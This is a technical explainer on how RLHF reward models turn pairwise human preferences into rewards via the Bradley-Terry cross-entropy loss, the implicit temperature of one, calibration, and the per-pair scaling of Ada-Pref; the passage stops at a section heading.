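# The scale of reward differences in RLHF: the fixed temperature in the cross-entropy preference loss, and the alternatives

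## How pairwise comparisons train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. It suits goals that people recognise easily but struggle to write down, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. In today's language models, RLHF is one part of post-training, which also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

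RLHF relies on a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score and is trained to score preferred responses higher. Training uses a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. A temperature determines how strongly a given difference affects that probability, and the formula implicitly sets it to one for every person and every pair. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

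### The pipeline

In the first of RLHF's three steps, people compare responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), hired labellers read a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better one. The released dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

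*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual reason for asking raters to compare responses instead of scoring them. A rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but may still confidently pick the more accurate or the safer of two responses.

The second step is to fit the reward model. Developers usually take a language model that can already follow instructions and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together.

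In the third step, the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as. Stiennon and colleagues included this KL penalty partly because a reward model is reliable only on responses that resemble its training data. The penalty also makes the size of the rewards matter as well as their order, because training balances reward against the penalty.

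### From two rewards to a loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). An item three times as strong as its rival has a 75% chance of winning.

Reward models may output negative numbers, so the strength becomes an exponential, p = e^r, where r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

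P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. The formula is the form of the Bradley-Terry model that RLHF uses. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For a labelled pair, the reward gap Δ is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one.

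Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the model to deep reinforcement learning. Their labellers watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and said which they preferred. Christiano and colleagues likened the reward to the Elo rating in chess, where a difference in points predicts who wins. They also assumed that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice, so they added a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95%.

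A chess player's performance varies from game to game, but a response is a fixed piece of text, so the randomness in a preference has to come from the annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every response has a true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and always picks the one with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. The probability is then the share of annotators who would choose A. If the biases follow a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a slightly different curve. The Bradley-Terry formula can also describe a single person whose choices vary, so the formula alone doesn't show whether annotators disagree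 with each other or are individually inconsistent.

Fitting the reward model means choosing the network's parameters so that the observed choices come out as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(Δ) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. What remains for each pair is

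loss = −log σ(Δ),

the negative log-likelihood of the choice. Its full name is the cross-entropy preference loss, and "the standard loss" will do for short. It has earned the name: *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still presents it as the standard recipe, with labels that come from people, from a carefully prompted language model, or from both.

If the preferred response has a reward of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1. The predicted probability of the choice is then σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^−1) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person had picked the other response, the gap would be −1, the predicted probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69.

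Training follows the slope of the loss, −(1 − σ(Δ)). The slope is negative because widening the gap lowers the loss, and its size is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. This size is the strength of the push to widen the gap, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The pair that the model ranks wrongly therefore gets a push about 2.7 times as strong as the pair it ranks correctly by the same amount. The push weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

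Adding 100 to both rewards makes them 101.5 and 100.5, but the gap is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. The constant can even differ between prompts, as long as each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. A reward of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and developers can choose where to set zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations.

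Multiplying the rewards by a constant, unlike adding one, changes the loss. Doubling the original rewards to 3 and 1 increases the gap to 2 and the predicted probability to 0.88, and reduces the loss to 0.13. The standard loss therefore leaves the zero point of the rewards free but fixes their units, because a gap of a given size always corresponds to the same predicted probability.

### Reading a gap as log-odds

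That tie is easiest to see by running the formula backwards. If a fraction p of people choose A, the odds of A are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Solving p = σ(Δ) for the gap gives

Δ = ln(p/(1−p)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap simply is the log-odds of the preference.

Suppose 90 out of 100 people prefer A to B, and let Δ be A's reward minus B's. The average loss is −0.9 log σ(Δ) − 0.1 log σ(−Δ), because the gap has the opposite sign for the ten people who prefer B. The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − 0.9, which is zero when the gap is ln 9, or 2.20. If 70 out of 100 people prefer A, the gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states more generally that minimising the logistic loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the distribution of human labels and the predicted one, so training moves the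 model's win probabilities towards the human win rates.

| Share of people who prefer A | Odds | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The reward gap grows more from 90% to 99% than from 50% to 90%. There is no entry for 100% because no finite gap fits it. If all 100 people prefer A, widening the gap always lowers the loss slightly, so only something outside the formula, such as a short training run or a penalty on large parameters, can stop the gap from growing. Lambert notes that the most common practice is to make one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Christiano and colleagues recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each side, which makes the best gap zero.

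### Accuracy and calibration

Developers test a reward model on pairs kept out of training. Preference accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Their reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labellers in the fifth with 69.6%.

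Disagreement among labellers limits how high those figures can go. Two labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, and no model can predict every label when the labels conflict. The highest possible score depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a model that always chose the majority's preference would score 72.6%. If every pair instead splits in the same proportion, the split must be about 84 to 16, and the same model would score 84%. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, so a score of 72% might be nearly the best possible or well below it.

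Accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts the same as a gap of 10.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a reward model is well calibrated, people should prefer the higher-scoring response in about 90% of pairs with a score gap near 2.20. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, tests this directly by plotting accuracy on held-out pairs against the difference in score, Δ, with the curve 1/(1 + e^−Δ) for comparison. A model trained and tested only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. One trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, as people chose the higher-scoring response a bit more often than the scores implied.

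This is good evidence that the standard loss can produce score gaps that match the preference probabilities they are meant to represent. But the Anthropic team kept only comparisons where the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference, so the test leaves out many near-ties. The team also trusted the scores only within the range they had tested, after seeing reinforcement learning push well beyond that range and fail.

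Not every reward model is automatically calibrated, either. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used open-source reward models to estimate preference probabilities. To correct for possible overconfidence, it sorted the predictions into bins and replaced each one with the observed frequency of people's choices in its bin. On two datasets, this brought the predictions closer to the frequencies in held-out data.

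A reward model's calibration can change without any change in its accuracy. If every reward is multiplied by three, accuracy stays the same because every gap keeps its sign. But a predicted probability of 73% becomes 95%, so a well-calibrated model becomes badly overconfident.

### Most pairs have one label

The arithmetic with 90 people out of 100 describes a situation that hardly ever occurs in practice. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover as many comparisons as possible, even though they knew that, where they had enough overlapping labels, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Ouyang and colleagues also gave most comparisons to a single contractor, because of cost. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses don't show how often people disagree, because they all record one person's opinion.

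Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, found that most existing datasets have too few repeated labels to estimate preference probabilities reliably. They generated their own labels by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, vote under randomly chosen personas. They then trained judge models, which output a probability as text, on two datasets of 50,000 votes: 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, or 50,000 pairs with one. On one of their base models, the best version trained on single votes predicted the vote shares with a mean squared error of 0.076, against 0.097 for the best version trained on ten votes per pair. The comparison isn't clean, because the two versions also differed in training method and the voters were not people, but it suggests that collecting one label per pair may be a sensible use of a labeling budget.

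A few labels per pair give only a rough estimate of the true probability. With three annotators, the share preferring one response can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which correspond to log-odds of −∞, −0.69, 0.69 and ∞. Even ten annotators will be unanimous about 35% of the time on a pair where 90% of people would prefer the same response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) shows that using few annotators per pair adds an irreducible term to the measured error, but minimising that error is still a sound way to find a well-calibrated model.

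Calibration tests make up for the shortage of labels per pair by pooling different pairs with similar reward gaps, but pooling can hide errors on individual pairs. Suppose annotators split 50/50 on half the pairs and 80/20 on the other half. A reward model that predicts 65% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, even though its prediction is wrong for each of them.

Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same Bradley-Terry formula. One leaderboard compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million contests, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is enough to estimate every strength directly. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in a single comparison, labelled once by one person, so the network has to use other pairs to estimate the gap. If nine in ten of the pairs that resemble a given pair went the same way, the loss over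 all of them is lowest when the gap is near 2.20. Which pairs count as alike, and therefore the fitted gap, depends on the features that the network has learned.

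## The standard loss as the case of temperature one

To make the exchange rate between reward gaps and probabilities explicit, divide the gap by a temperature T before applying the logistic function:

p = σ(Δ/T).

The loss for a labelled pair becomes −log σ(Δ/T), and T = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model and the standard loss. A higher temperature means noisier choices. When the gap Δ is 2.20, people choose the better response 99% of the time at T = 0.5, 90% at T = 1, 75% at T = 2 and 63% at T = 4. This share approaches 50% as T grows. Some papers write the same model with a rationality parameter β = 1/T that multiplies the gap. This temperature describes the people who choose and is unrelated to the sampling temperature, which controls how random a chatbot's output is.

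Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every reward difference. It takes the square root of the odds, so a preference probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) drops to 75% (3 to 1). This example comes from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which used simulated labellers of varying reliability.

### Noise with a scale of one

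The temperature has a natural reading as an amount of noise. The assumptions that Sun and colleagues give for the Bradley-Terry formula fix that amount from the start, by using a standard logistic distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) leaves it open at first. Suppose the difference between the two noisy totals follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, with mean Δ and scale s. The person picks the better response whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

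1 − 1/(1 + e^(Δ/s)) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/s)) = σ(Δ/s).

The temperature is therefore the scale of the noise. To derive the Bradley-Terry model from this, the paper's proof assumes that the difference is logistic, that its mean is the difference between the two rewards, and that its scale is one. The standard loss makes this choice of scale implicitly.

The standard loss assumes that the noise in a comparison follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one, which has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. One unit of reward is therefore a little over half a standard deviation of that noise, so the inconsistency of human comparisons sets the scale of the rewards.

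The psychologist Louis Thurstone did this openly in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, every stimulus (a handwriting specimen, say) has a value on a psychological scale, but the impression it makes varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone called the spread of those impressions the discriminal dispersion. With normally distributed impressions, the law is

S₁ − S₂ = x √(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂),

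where S₁ and S₂ are the two scale values, d₁ and d₂ are the two dispersions and ρ is the correlation between the impressions. The number x comes from the choices. It is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of people who prefer the first stimulus, so a share of 75% gives x = 0.67.

The law has too many unknowns to be very useful as it stands, so Thurstone listed simplified versions. The simplest, Case V, sets the correlation to zero and makes all the dispersions equal to a single number d. The square root then becomes d√2 for every pair, and the separation between two stimuli depends only on x. Replacing the normal curve with the logistic one gives the Bradley-Terry model with a constant temperature.

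Thurstone treated equal dispersions as an approximation that might fail. *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, also from 1927, lets the dispersions differ and uses the dispersion of one chosen stimulus as the unit of the scale. Five years later, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* compared Case V with Case III, which allows unequal dispersions, and proposed a criterion for choosing between them for a given set of data. Anyone who trains a reward model with the standard loss has chosen the equivalent of Case V, usually without checking whether it suits the data.

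### Why choices cannot reveal a global temperature

A single T shared by every person and every pair cannot be estimated from the data, so T = 1 remains an assumption.

Multiplying all the rewards and the temperature by the same positive number c leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because each reward gap Δ becomes cΔ and σ(cΔ/(cT)) = σ(Δ/T). The rewards r with temperature T and the rewards cr with temperature cT therefore give every possible dataset the same probability, so they cannot be told apart from preference labels, however many there are.

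The same point shows up in the best gap for a single pair. If a share p of people prefer A to B, the same calculation as before, with Δ/T in place of Δ, gives

Δ = T ln(p/(1 − p)),

so the best gap is the temperature times the log-odds. For a 90% preference that is 2.20 at T = 1 and 8.79 at T = 4. Conversely, if people really have a temperature of 4 and the developer uses the standard loss, every fitted gap comes out at a quarter of its true size.

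Fixing the temperature at one does little harm. It doesn't change the order of the responses, so preference accuracy stays the same. Calibration is also unaffected, because the fitted reward gaps still match the observed choice frequencies. The size of the rewards matters later, in reinforcement learning, because it affects their weight relative to the KL penalty, but the developer can offset this by changing the KL coefficient.

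Statistical work on the Bradley-Terry model rarely mentions the temperature, because the model already fixes the scale. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires only that the scores sum to zero. This fixes the free additive constant, and with T set to one, nothing else is left to fix. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the usual condition under which comparisons among a fixed set of items determine the scores up to an added constant, which is that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many earlier results showing that maximum likelihood, the principle behind the standard loss, recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. If people have some other constant temperature, those results still apply, but the fit recovers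 r/T.

### Fixing the size of the reward

The ambiguity disappears when something other than the choices determines the size of the rewards, most clearly in an experiment where the researchers already know the reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a delivery game in which players lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. They then asked which of two routes people preferred and compared how well a given preference model predicted the answers under different conditions. Game points have no set relation to log-odds, so the researchers tried a range of scaling constants and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy. They note that multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves the order of policies unchanged and affects the predicted choices only as a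 temperature would. Because they knew the reward, the fitted constant was an estimate of 1/T, with rewards measured in points.

A constraint on the reward can also fix its scale when the reward is unknown. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to personalise a model from a user's pairwise choices. It describes each response by its scores on a fixed list of measures, 29 of them for summaries of radiology reports, and assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of those scores, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The log-odds of a choice are the weighted sum of the score differences, divided by the temperature.

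Suppose there are only two measures, and the log-odds that best fit the choices are 1.5 times the difference in the first measure plus 0.5 times the difference in the second. These coefficients are the weights divided by the temperature T. They add up to 2, and the weights must add up to 1, so T is 0.5 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Without that constraint, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 with a temperature of 1 would fit the choices equally well. The comparisons must also vary enough to separate the measures. If two measures always rise and fall together, more choices won't make it possible to tell which one the user cares about.

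The temperature found this way depends on the convention for scaling the weights. If Shen and colleagues had required the largest weight to equal one, the same choices would have given weights of 1 and 0.33 and a temperature of 0.67. A temperature is meaningful only relative to a stated scale of rewards, so there is no fact about whether people have a temperature of one apart from that scale.

Shen and colleagues rescale the score differences to lie between −1 and 1, so the weighted sum stays in that range too. With T fixed at 1, the model could only predict probabilities between 27% and 73%, so it couldn't describe a user who makes the same choice nine times out of ten. Reward models for language models usually avoid this problem because their output has no upper limit. When people are more consistent than T = 1 implies, the network learns larger reward differences.

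### Where a global temperature still matters

The proof applies to the best possible fit and assumes that only the choices limit the size of the reward gaps. Real training stops before reaching that fit and usually constrains the network's parameters, so the value of T can matter. How much it matters depends partly on which of two losses the developer uses.

The first is the negative log-likelihood, −log σ(Δ/T). Its slope has size (1/T)(1 − σ(Δ/T)), and the factor 1/T shrinks the slope for every pair when the temperature is high. The second, −T log σ(Δ/T), multiplies the loss by T to cancel that factor, so its slope has size 1 − σ(Δ/T). The table gives the size of each slope at three gaps, the first for a pair the model ranks wrongly.

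| Reward gap | Standard loss, T = 1 | −log σ(Δ/T), T = 4 | −T log σ(Δ/T), T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.156 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.378 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 0.119 |

At a reward gap of 2, the size of the gradient is 0.119 for both losses when the temperature is 1. Raising the temperature to 4 lowers it to 0.094 with the first loss and raises it to 0.378 with the second. Readers of the claim that "a higher temperature increases the gradient" therefore need to know which loss it refers to.

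For a single global T, the two columns on the right differ only by a factor of four, which a developer could put into the learning rate instead. Adam, a popular training algorithm, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so it largely cancels such a factor anyway. The relative push on different pairs matters more. At T = 1, a pair with a gap of −2 gets more than seven times the push of a pair with a gap of 2. At T = 4, the ratio is 1.6 with either loss. A high temperature spreads the training effort more evenly over the pairs and keeps pushing on pairs that the standard loss barely pushes.

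As T grows large, the magnitude of the gradient of −T log σ(Δ/T) with respect to Δ approaches one half for every pair, whether ranked correctly or not. As T approaches zero, it approaches one for wrongly ranked pairs and zero for correctly ranked pairs.

Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, is one of the restraints that make the choice of T matter. As a simplified stand-in, suppose we add a penalty of 0.05Δ² to the loss of a pair whose single label favours A. With the standard loss, the gap settles at 1.63, which implies an 84% preference for A. With −log σ(Δ/T) and T = 4, it settles at 1.08, which implies only 57%. If the loss is also multiplied by T, the gap is 3.14 and the preference 69%. We can write the gap as Tu, where u is the log-odds that the model predicts. The penalty then becomes 0.05T²u², so choosing a temperature in this setting amounts to choosing how strongly to regularise.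 A temperature of 4 gives the same predicted probabilities as the standard loss with 16 times the penalty, or four times the penalty if the loss is multiplied by T.

Having only one label per pair has a similar effect, because the labels for each pair are then unanimous. If the network is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, the reward gaps keep growing until training ends, and the temperature influences how large they get. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill show the harm this can do in a simulation where an agent should water every tomato in a small garden. The preference data compare the agent's behaviour with that of a cautious reference policy that visits only three of the tomatoes, and early in training the reference is nearly always preferred. Without a penalty, the standard loss kept raising the reward for whatever the reference did, so the agent learned to copy it and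 never explored the rest of the garden. Penalizing the size of the learned correction solved the problem.

Learning from noisier people also takes more labels. For two responses of nearly equal quality, the share of people who prefer the better one is about 1/2 + Δ/(4T), where Δ is the difference in reward and T is the temperature. The number of labels needed to distinguish this share from an even split grows with the square of T, so doubling the temperature roughly quadruples the number. In the tomato garden, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that raising the simulated labellers' temperature from 1 to 1.1 had no effect on the final behaviour, but raising it to 2 made the behaviour worse. The extra noise probably explains much of that, but perhaps not all. Their method learns a correction to a reward function that a person has already written, so the function's units are fixed. If labellers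 have a temperature of 2, a loss that assumes a temperature of 1 fits their choices best with rewards half the true size, so the correction has to shrink the original function as well as repair it.

In robotics, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set the temperature by hand when they trained a Bradley-Terry reward model as a baseline for their own method in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*. They multiplied the rewards by 0.5 for tasks in which a robot hand turns an object, by 10 for balancing a pole on a cart and by 3 for the remaining tasks. They call this multiplier the temperature, but it is 1/T in the sense used here, so their values of T are 2, 0.1 and 0.33. Setting T makes sense in their case because their network limits its output to the range from −1 to 1 and they apply weight decay, so the reward gaps can't freely grow as large as the choices require. Benchmarks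 are needed to test whether tuning a global T improves a language reward model, whose reward gaps can grow more freely.

### What a constant temperature assumes

Setting a global temperature to the wrong value mostly just changes the units of the reward. It is a more serious problem if no single value is right. The standard loss assumes that the noise is the same for all annotators, prompts and pairs, that it has a logistic shape, and that how consistently people choose a response measures how much better it is.

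Annotators are probably not all equally noisy. An expert who checks each claim and a tired contractor who skims will differ in how often they pick the response they would prefer on reflection. Researchers have developed ways to estimate a temperature for each annotator.

Some pairs and prompts are also harder to judge than others. Most people can compare two jokes about cats, but comparing two long proofs takes training and patience. The way researchers ask the question affects people's choices too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues found that choices followed a given preference model more closely when the screen displayed the quantity that model relies on, such as the points earned along each route. When they taught people a more demanding rule in one game and then moved them to another, the training had no detectable effect, which they suspect was because of fatigue.

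*ResponseRank* points out that rewards are comparable only between items linked by similar comparisons. If a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, the rescaling proof applies to each group separately. If judges of poetry had four times the temperature of judges of code, the gaps between poems would shrink to a quarter of their proper size relative to the gaps between programs. The order within each group would still be right, but reinforcement learning on both kinds of prompt at once would give less weight to writing better poems than people's preferences warrant.

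The logistic shape matters mainly for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. If 75% of people agree on one pair and 99% on another, the second reward gap is 4.2 times the first under the logistic curve and 3.4 times under Thurstone's normal curve. Both curves put the pairs in the same order, so the distortion is modest. Errors unrelated to the gap, like the random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, are harder to accommodate because they limit how high agreement can go, and no choice of temperature can reproduce that limit. In a simulated walking task, Xie and colleagues flipped a random 30% of the labels, and the score of their Bradley-Terry baseline fell from 444 to 277. Their own method, which discards a reward function only if it conflicts with more labels than the expected number of errors, fell from 459 to 417, but it had somewhat of an advantage because they gave it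 the true error rate.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* doesn't assume logistic noise or equal noise across responses. Its model predicts a probability for each possible rating of a response, so it can represent wide uncertainty about one response, confidence about another and disagreement between two groups of raters about a third. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. The two also have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise assumptions.

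The assumption that the consistency of a preference measures its strength is the least statistical of the four and perhaps the most questionable. Suppose 99% of people prefer an email without a spelling mistake, though few care much, while only 60% prefer a medical answer with the correct dose to one with a dangerous error, because the error is easy to miss. The standard loss assigns a reward gap of 4.60 to the spelling mistake and 0.41 to the dose.

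In the same year he published the law of comparative judgment, Thurstone saw that people can notice two differences equally often even when the differences aren't equal. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C, in rising order of excellence. A's dispersion is two-thirds of B's, and B's is two-thirds of C's. B lies one of A's dispersions above A, and C lies one of B's dispersions above B, so the second difference is 1.5 times the first. Yet 71% of judges should prefer B to A, and the same share should prefer C to B.

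### How unequal noise can reverse a ranking

In Thurstone's example the unequal noise hides a difference in size. It can also put two responses in the wrong order.

The standard loss can rank responses wrongly when the temperature differs between comparisons. For example, three responses to the same prompt, y0, y1 and y2, might have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1. The people comparing y1 with y0 have a temperature of 4, perhaps because y1 is a technical answer that is hard to judge. Their log-odds of choosing y1 are 2/4 = 0.5, so 62% pick it. The people comparing y2 with y0 have a temperature of 1. Their log-odds of choosing y2 are 1/1 = 1, so 73% pick it. The standard loss treats log-odds as reward differences, so it places y1 at 0.5 above y0 and y2 at 1 above y0. It therefore wrongly ranks y2 first, and more labels of the same kind would only make that ranking more certain.

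The reversal depends on which people judge which pairs. If both groups judge both pairs in equal numbers, 75% of people pick y1 over y0 and 65% pick y2 over y0, which gives fitted gaps of 1.11 and 0.60. The ratio is slightly off, but the order is right, and it would be right for any mixture of temperatures. Each person's probability of choosing a response rises with its true gap, so the average over a fixed mixture of people does too. Randomly assigning annotators to pairs therefore protects the ranking from differences between people, but not from noise that comes from the responses themselves, as when everybody finds y1 hard to judge.

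Direct comparisons between y1 and y2 would also help. Suppose people with a temperature of 1 make these comparisons, and there are as many of them as there are comparisons of each response with y0. The log-odds in favour of y1 are then 1, and the best overall fit ranks the two responses correctly, with y1 at 1 and y2 at 0.5 above y0. If the people making the direct comparisons instead have a temperature of 4, like those comparing y1 with y0, the fit puts y1 ahead of y2 by only 0.02.

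The added comparisons also reveal a contradiction. Going from y0 to y2 and then to y1 gives log-odds of 1 + 1 = 2, while the direct comparison of y1 with y0 gives 0.5. No set of rewards can reproduce all three numbers, and the best fit gets every one wrong, predicting 62% where the data show 73%, and 73% where they show 62%. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies the general case, in which people's limited attention shrinks some reward gaps more than others. A Bradley-Terry reward can match the log-odds exactly only if they add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, and uneven attention generally breaks that condition. A developer with enough repeated labels could check whether the condition holds, but with one label per pair and few loops, they would usually miss the contradiction.

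Finding a contradiction doesn't reveal which comparison is noisy. If the temperature can differ from pair to pair, log-odds of 0.5 fit a gap of 2 at T = 4, a gap of 0.5 at T = 1, or any other gap if the temperature is twice the gap. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves more generally that, without further restrictions, choices alone can't separate reward from attention. Letting the temperature vary therefore requires either an assumption about how it varies or information beyond which response won.

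## Adaptive preference scaling: a scaling factor for every pair

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give each labelled pair its own scaling factor, τ, for the reward difference. Their method sets τ during training and needs no extra information from annotators. They call it Ada-Pref when it trains a reward model and Ada-DPO when it trains a language model directly on the preferences.

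They object that the standard loss makes the log-odds of a preference rise linearly with the reward gap, at the same rate for every pair. In the preprint, they worry that this makes the reward too inflexible to separate two responses that deserve very different scores. In the version presented at NeurIPS that December, they give another reason, which is that near a tie, a slight change in some feature can shift people's preferences a lot, and the logistic curve may rise too slowly to match.

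The linear relation between reward gaps and log-odds hardly constrains a single pair, because the network can set the gap to match any log-odds. It matters when pairs share responses or features, because then the gaps have to add up. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the two gaps of about 0.85 sum to 1.69, and the model predicts that 84% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75%, no set of rewards fits all three preferences exactly. A different curve from gaps to probabilities would fit other combinations, so whether one suits human choices better is an empirical question.

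Hong and colleagues saw drawbacks in the earlier alternatives. One used different losses for open-ended and closed questions, so someone had to sort the questions by type first. Another, the hinge loss, gives no incentive to widen the reward difference once it exceeds one, which makes very large differences hard to learn.

### Deriving the loss from a worst case

The new loss comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the worst case among a set of distributions close to the data. This technique is usually used to protect a model against changes in the data. Hong and colleagues instead use its mathematics to make the reward more flexible, and they define a separate worst case for every pair, whereas earlier work defined one for the whole training set.

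Take a labelled pair with reward gap Δ. Give a weight q to the quantity −Δ, which is positive when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and the remaining weight 1 − q to zero. The worst case is the q that makes the weighted sum as large as possible. With no restriction, q would be 1 for every wrongly ranked pair and 0 for every correctly ranked one. Two restraints keep it closer to one half, a penalty with weight τ0 and a hard cap ρ0:

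loss(Δ) = max over q of [−qΔ − τ0 KL(q, ½)], subject to KL(q, ½) ≤ ρ0.

KL(q, ½) measures how far the weights are from an even split. It equals ln 2 − H(q), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the binary entropy. H(q) is 0 when q is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when q is ½.

Suppose we drop the cap. The slope of the bracket with respect to q is −Δ − τ0 ln(q/(1 − q)), which is zero at q = σ(−Δ/τ0). Putting this q back into the bracket gives

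−τ0 log σ(Δ/τ0) − τ0 ln 2.

If τ0 is 1, this is the standard loss minus a constant, which doesn't affect training. The standard loss is therefore already a worst case of this kind. Its q is 1 − σ(Δ), which is also the size of its slope.

To bring the cap back, we can attach a price to exceeding it, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The price adds to τ0, because both multiply the same KL term, and τ is their sum. The calculation then runs as before with τ in place of τ0. After dropping a constant and writing ρ for ρ0 − ln 2, the loss for a pair is

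−τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρτ, minimised over τ between τ0 and τmax.

The first term is the tempered loss that keeps its factor of τ in front. It always favours a small τ, while the second term favours a large one because ρ is negative whenever the cap is tight enough to have an effect. Hong and colleagues add the upper limit τmax, which isn't part of the worst-case problem, because the best τ would otherwise grow without limit for some pairs. The settings τ0, τmax and ρ are the same for all pairs, and only τ differs.

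The algorithm sets τ each time a pair comes up in training. It starts at τ = 1 and takes a few steps of Newton's method, each of which subtracts from τ the first derivative of the loss with respect to τ divided by the second. If a step takes τ outside the allowed range, the algorithm sets it to the nearest limit. With ρ = −0.5 and a gap of 2, for example, τ goes from 1 to 1.32, 1.43 and 1.44, where it settles. The algorithm then holds τ fixed and updates the network. Hong and colleagues used three steps for robots and five for language models, which added negligible computation. They discard τ after training, since reinforcement learning uses only the reward.

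### Why clear preferences get a large scaling factor

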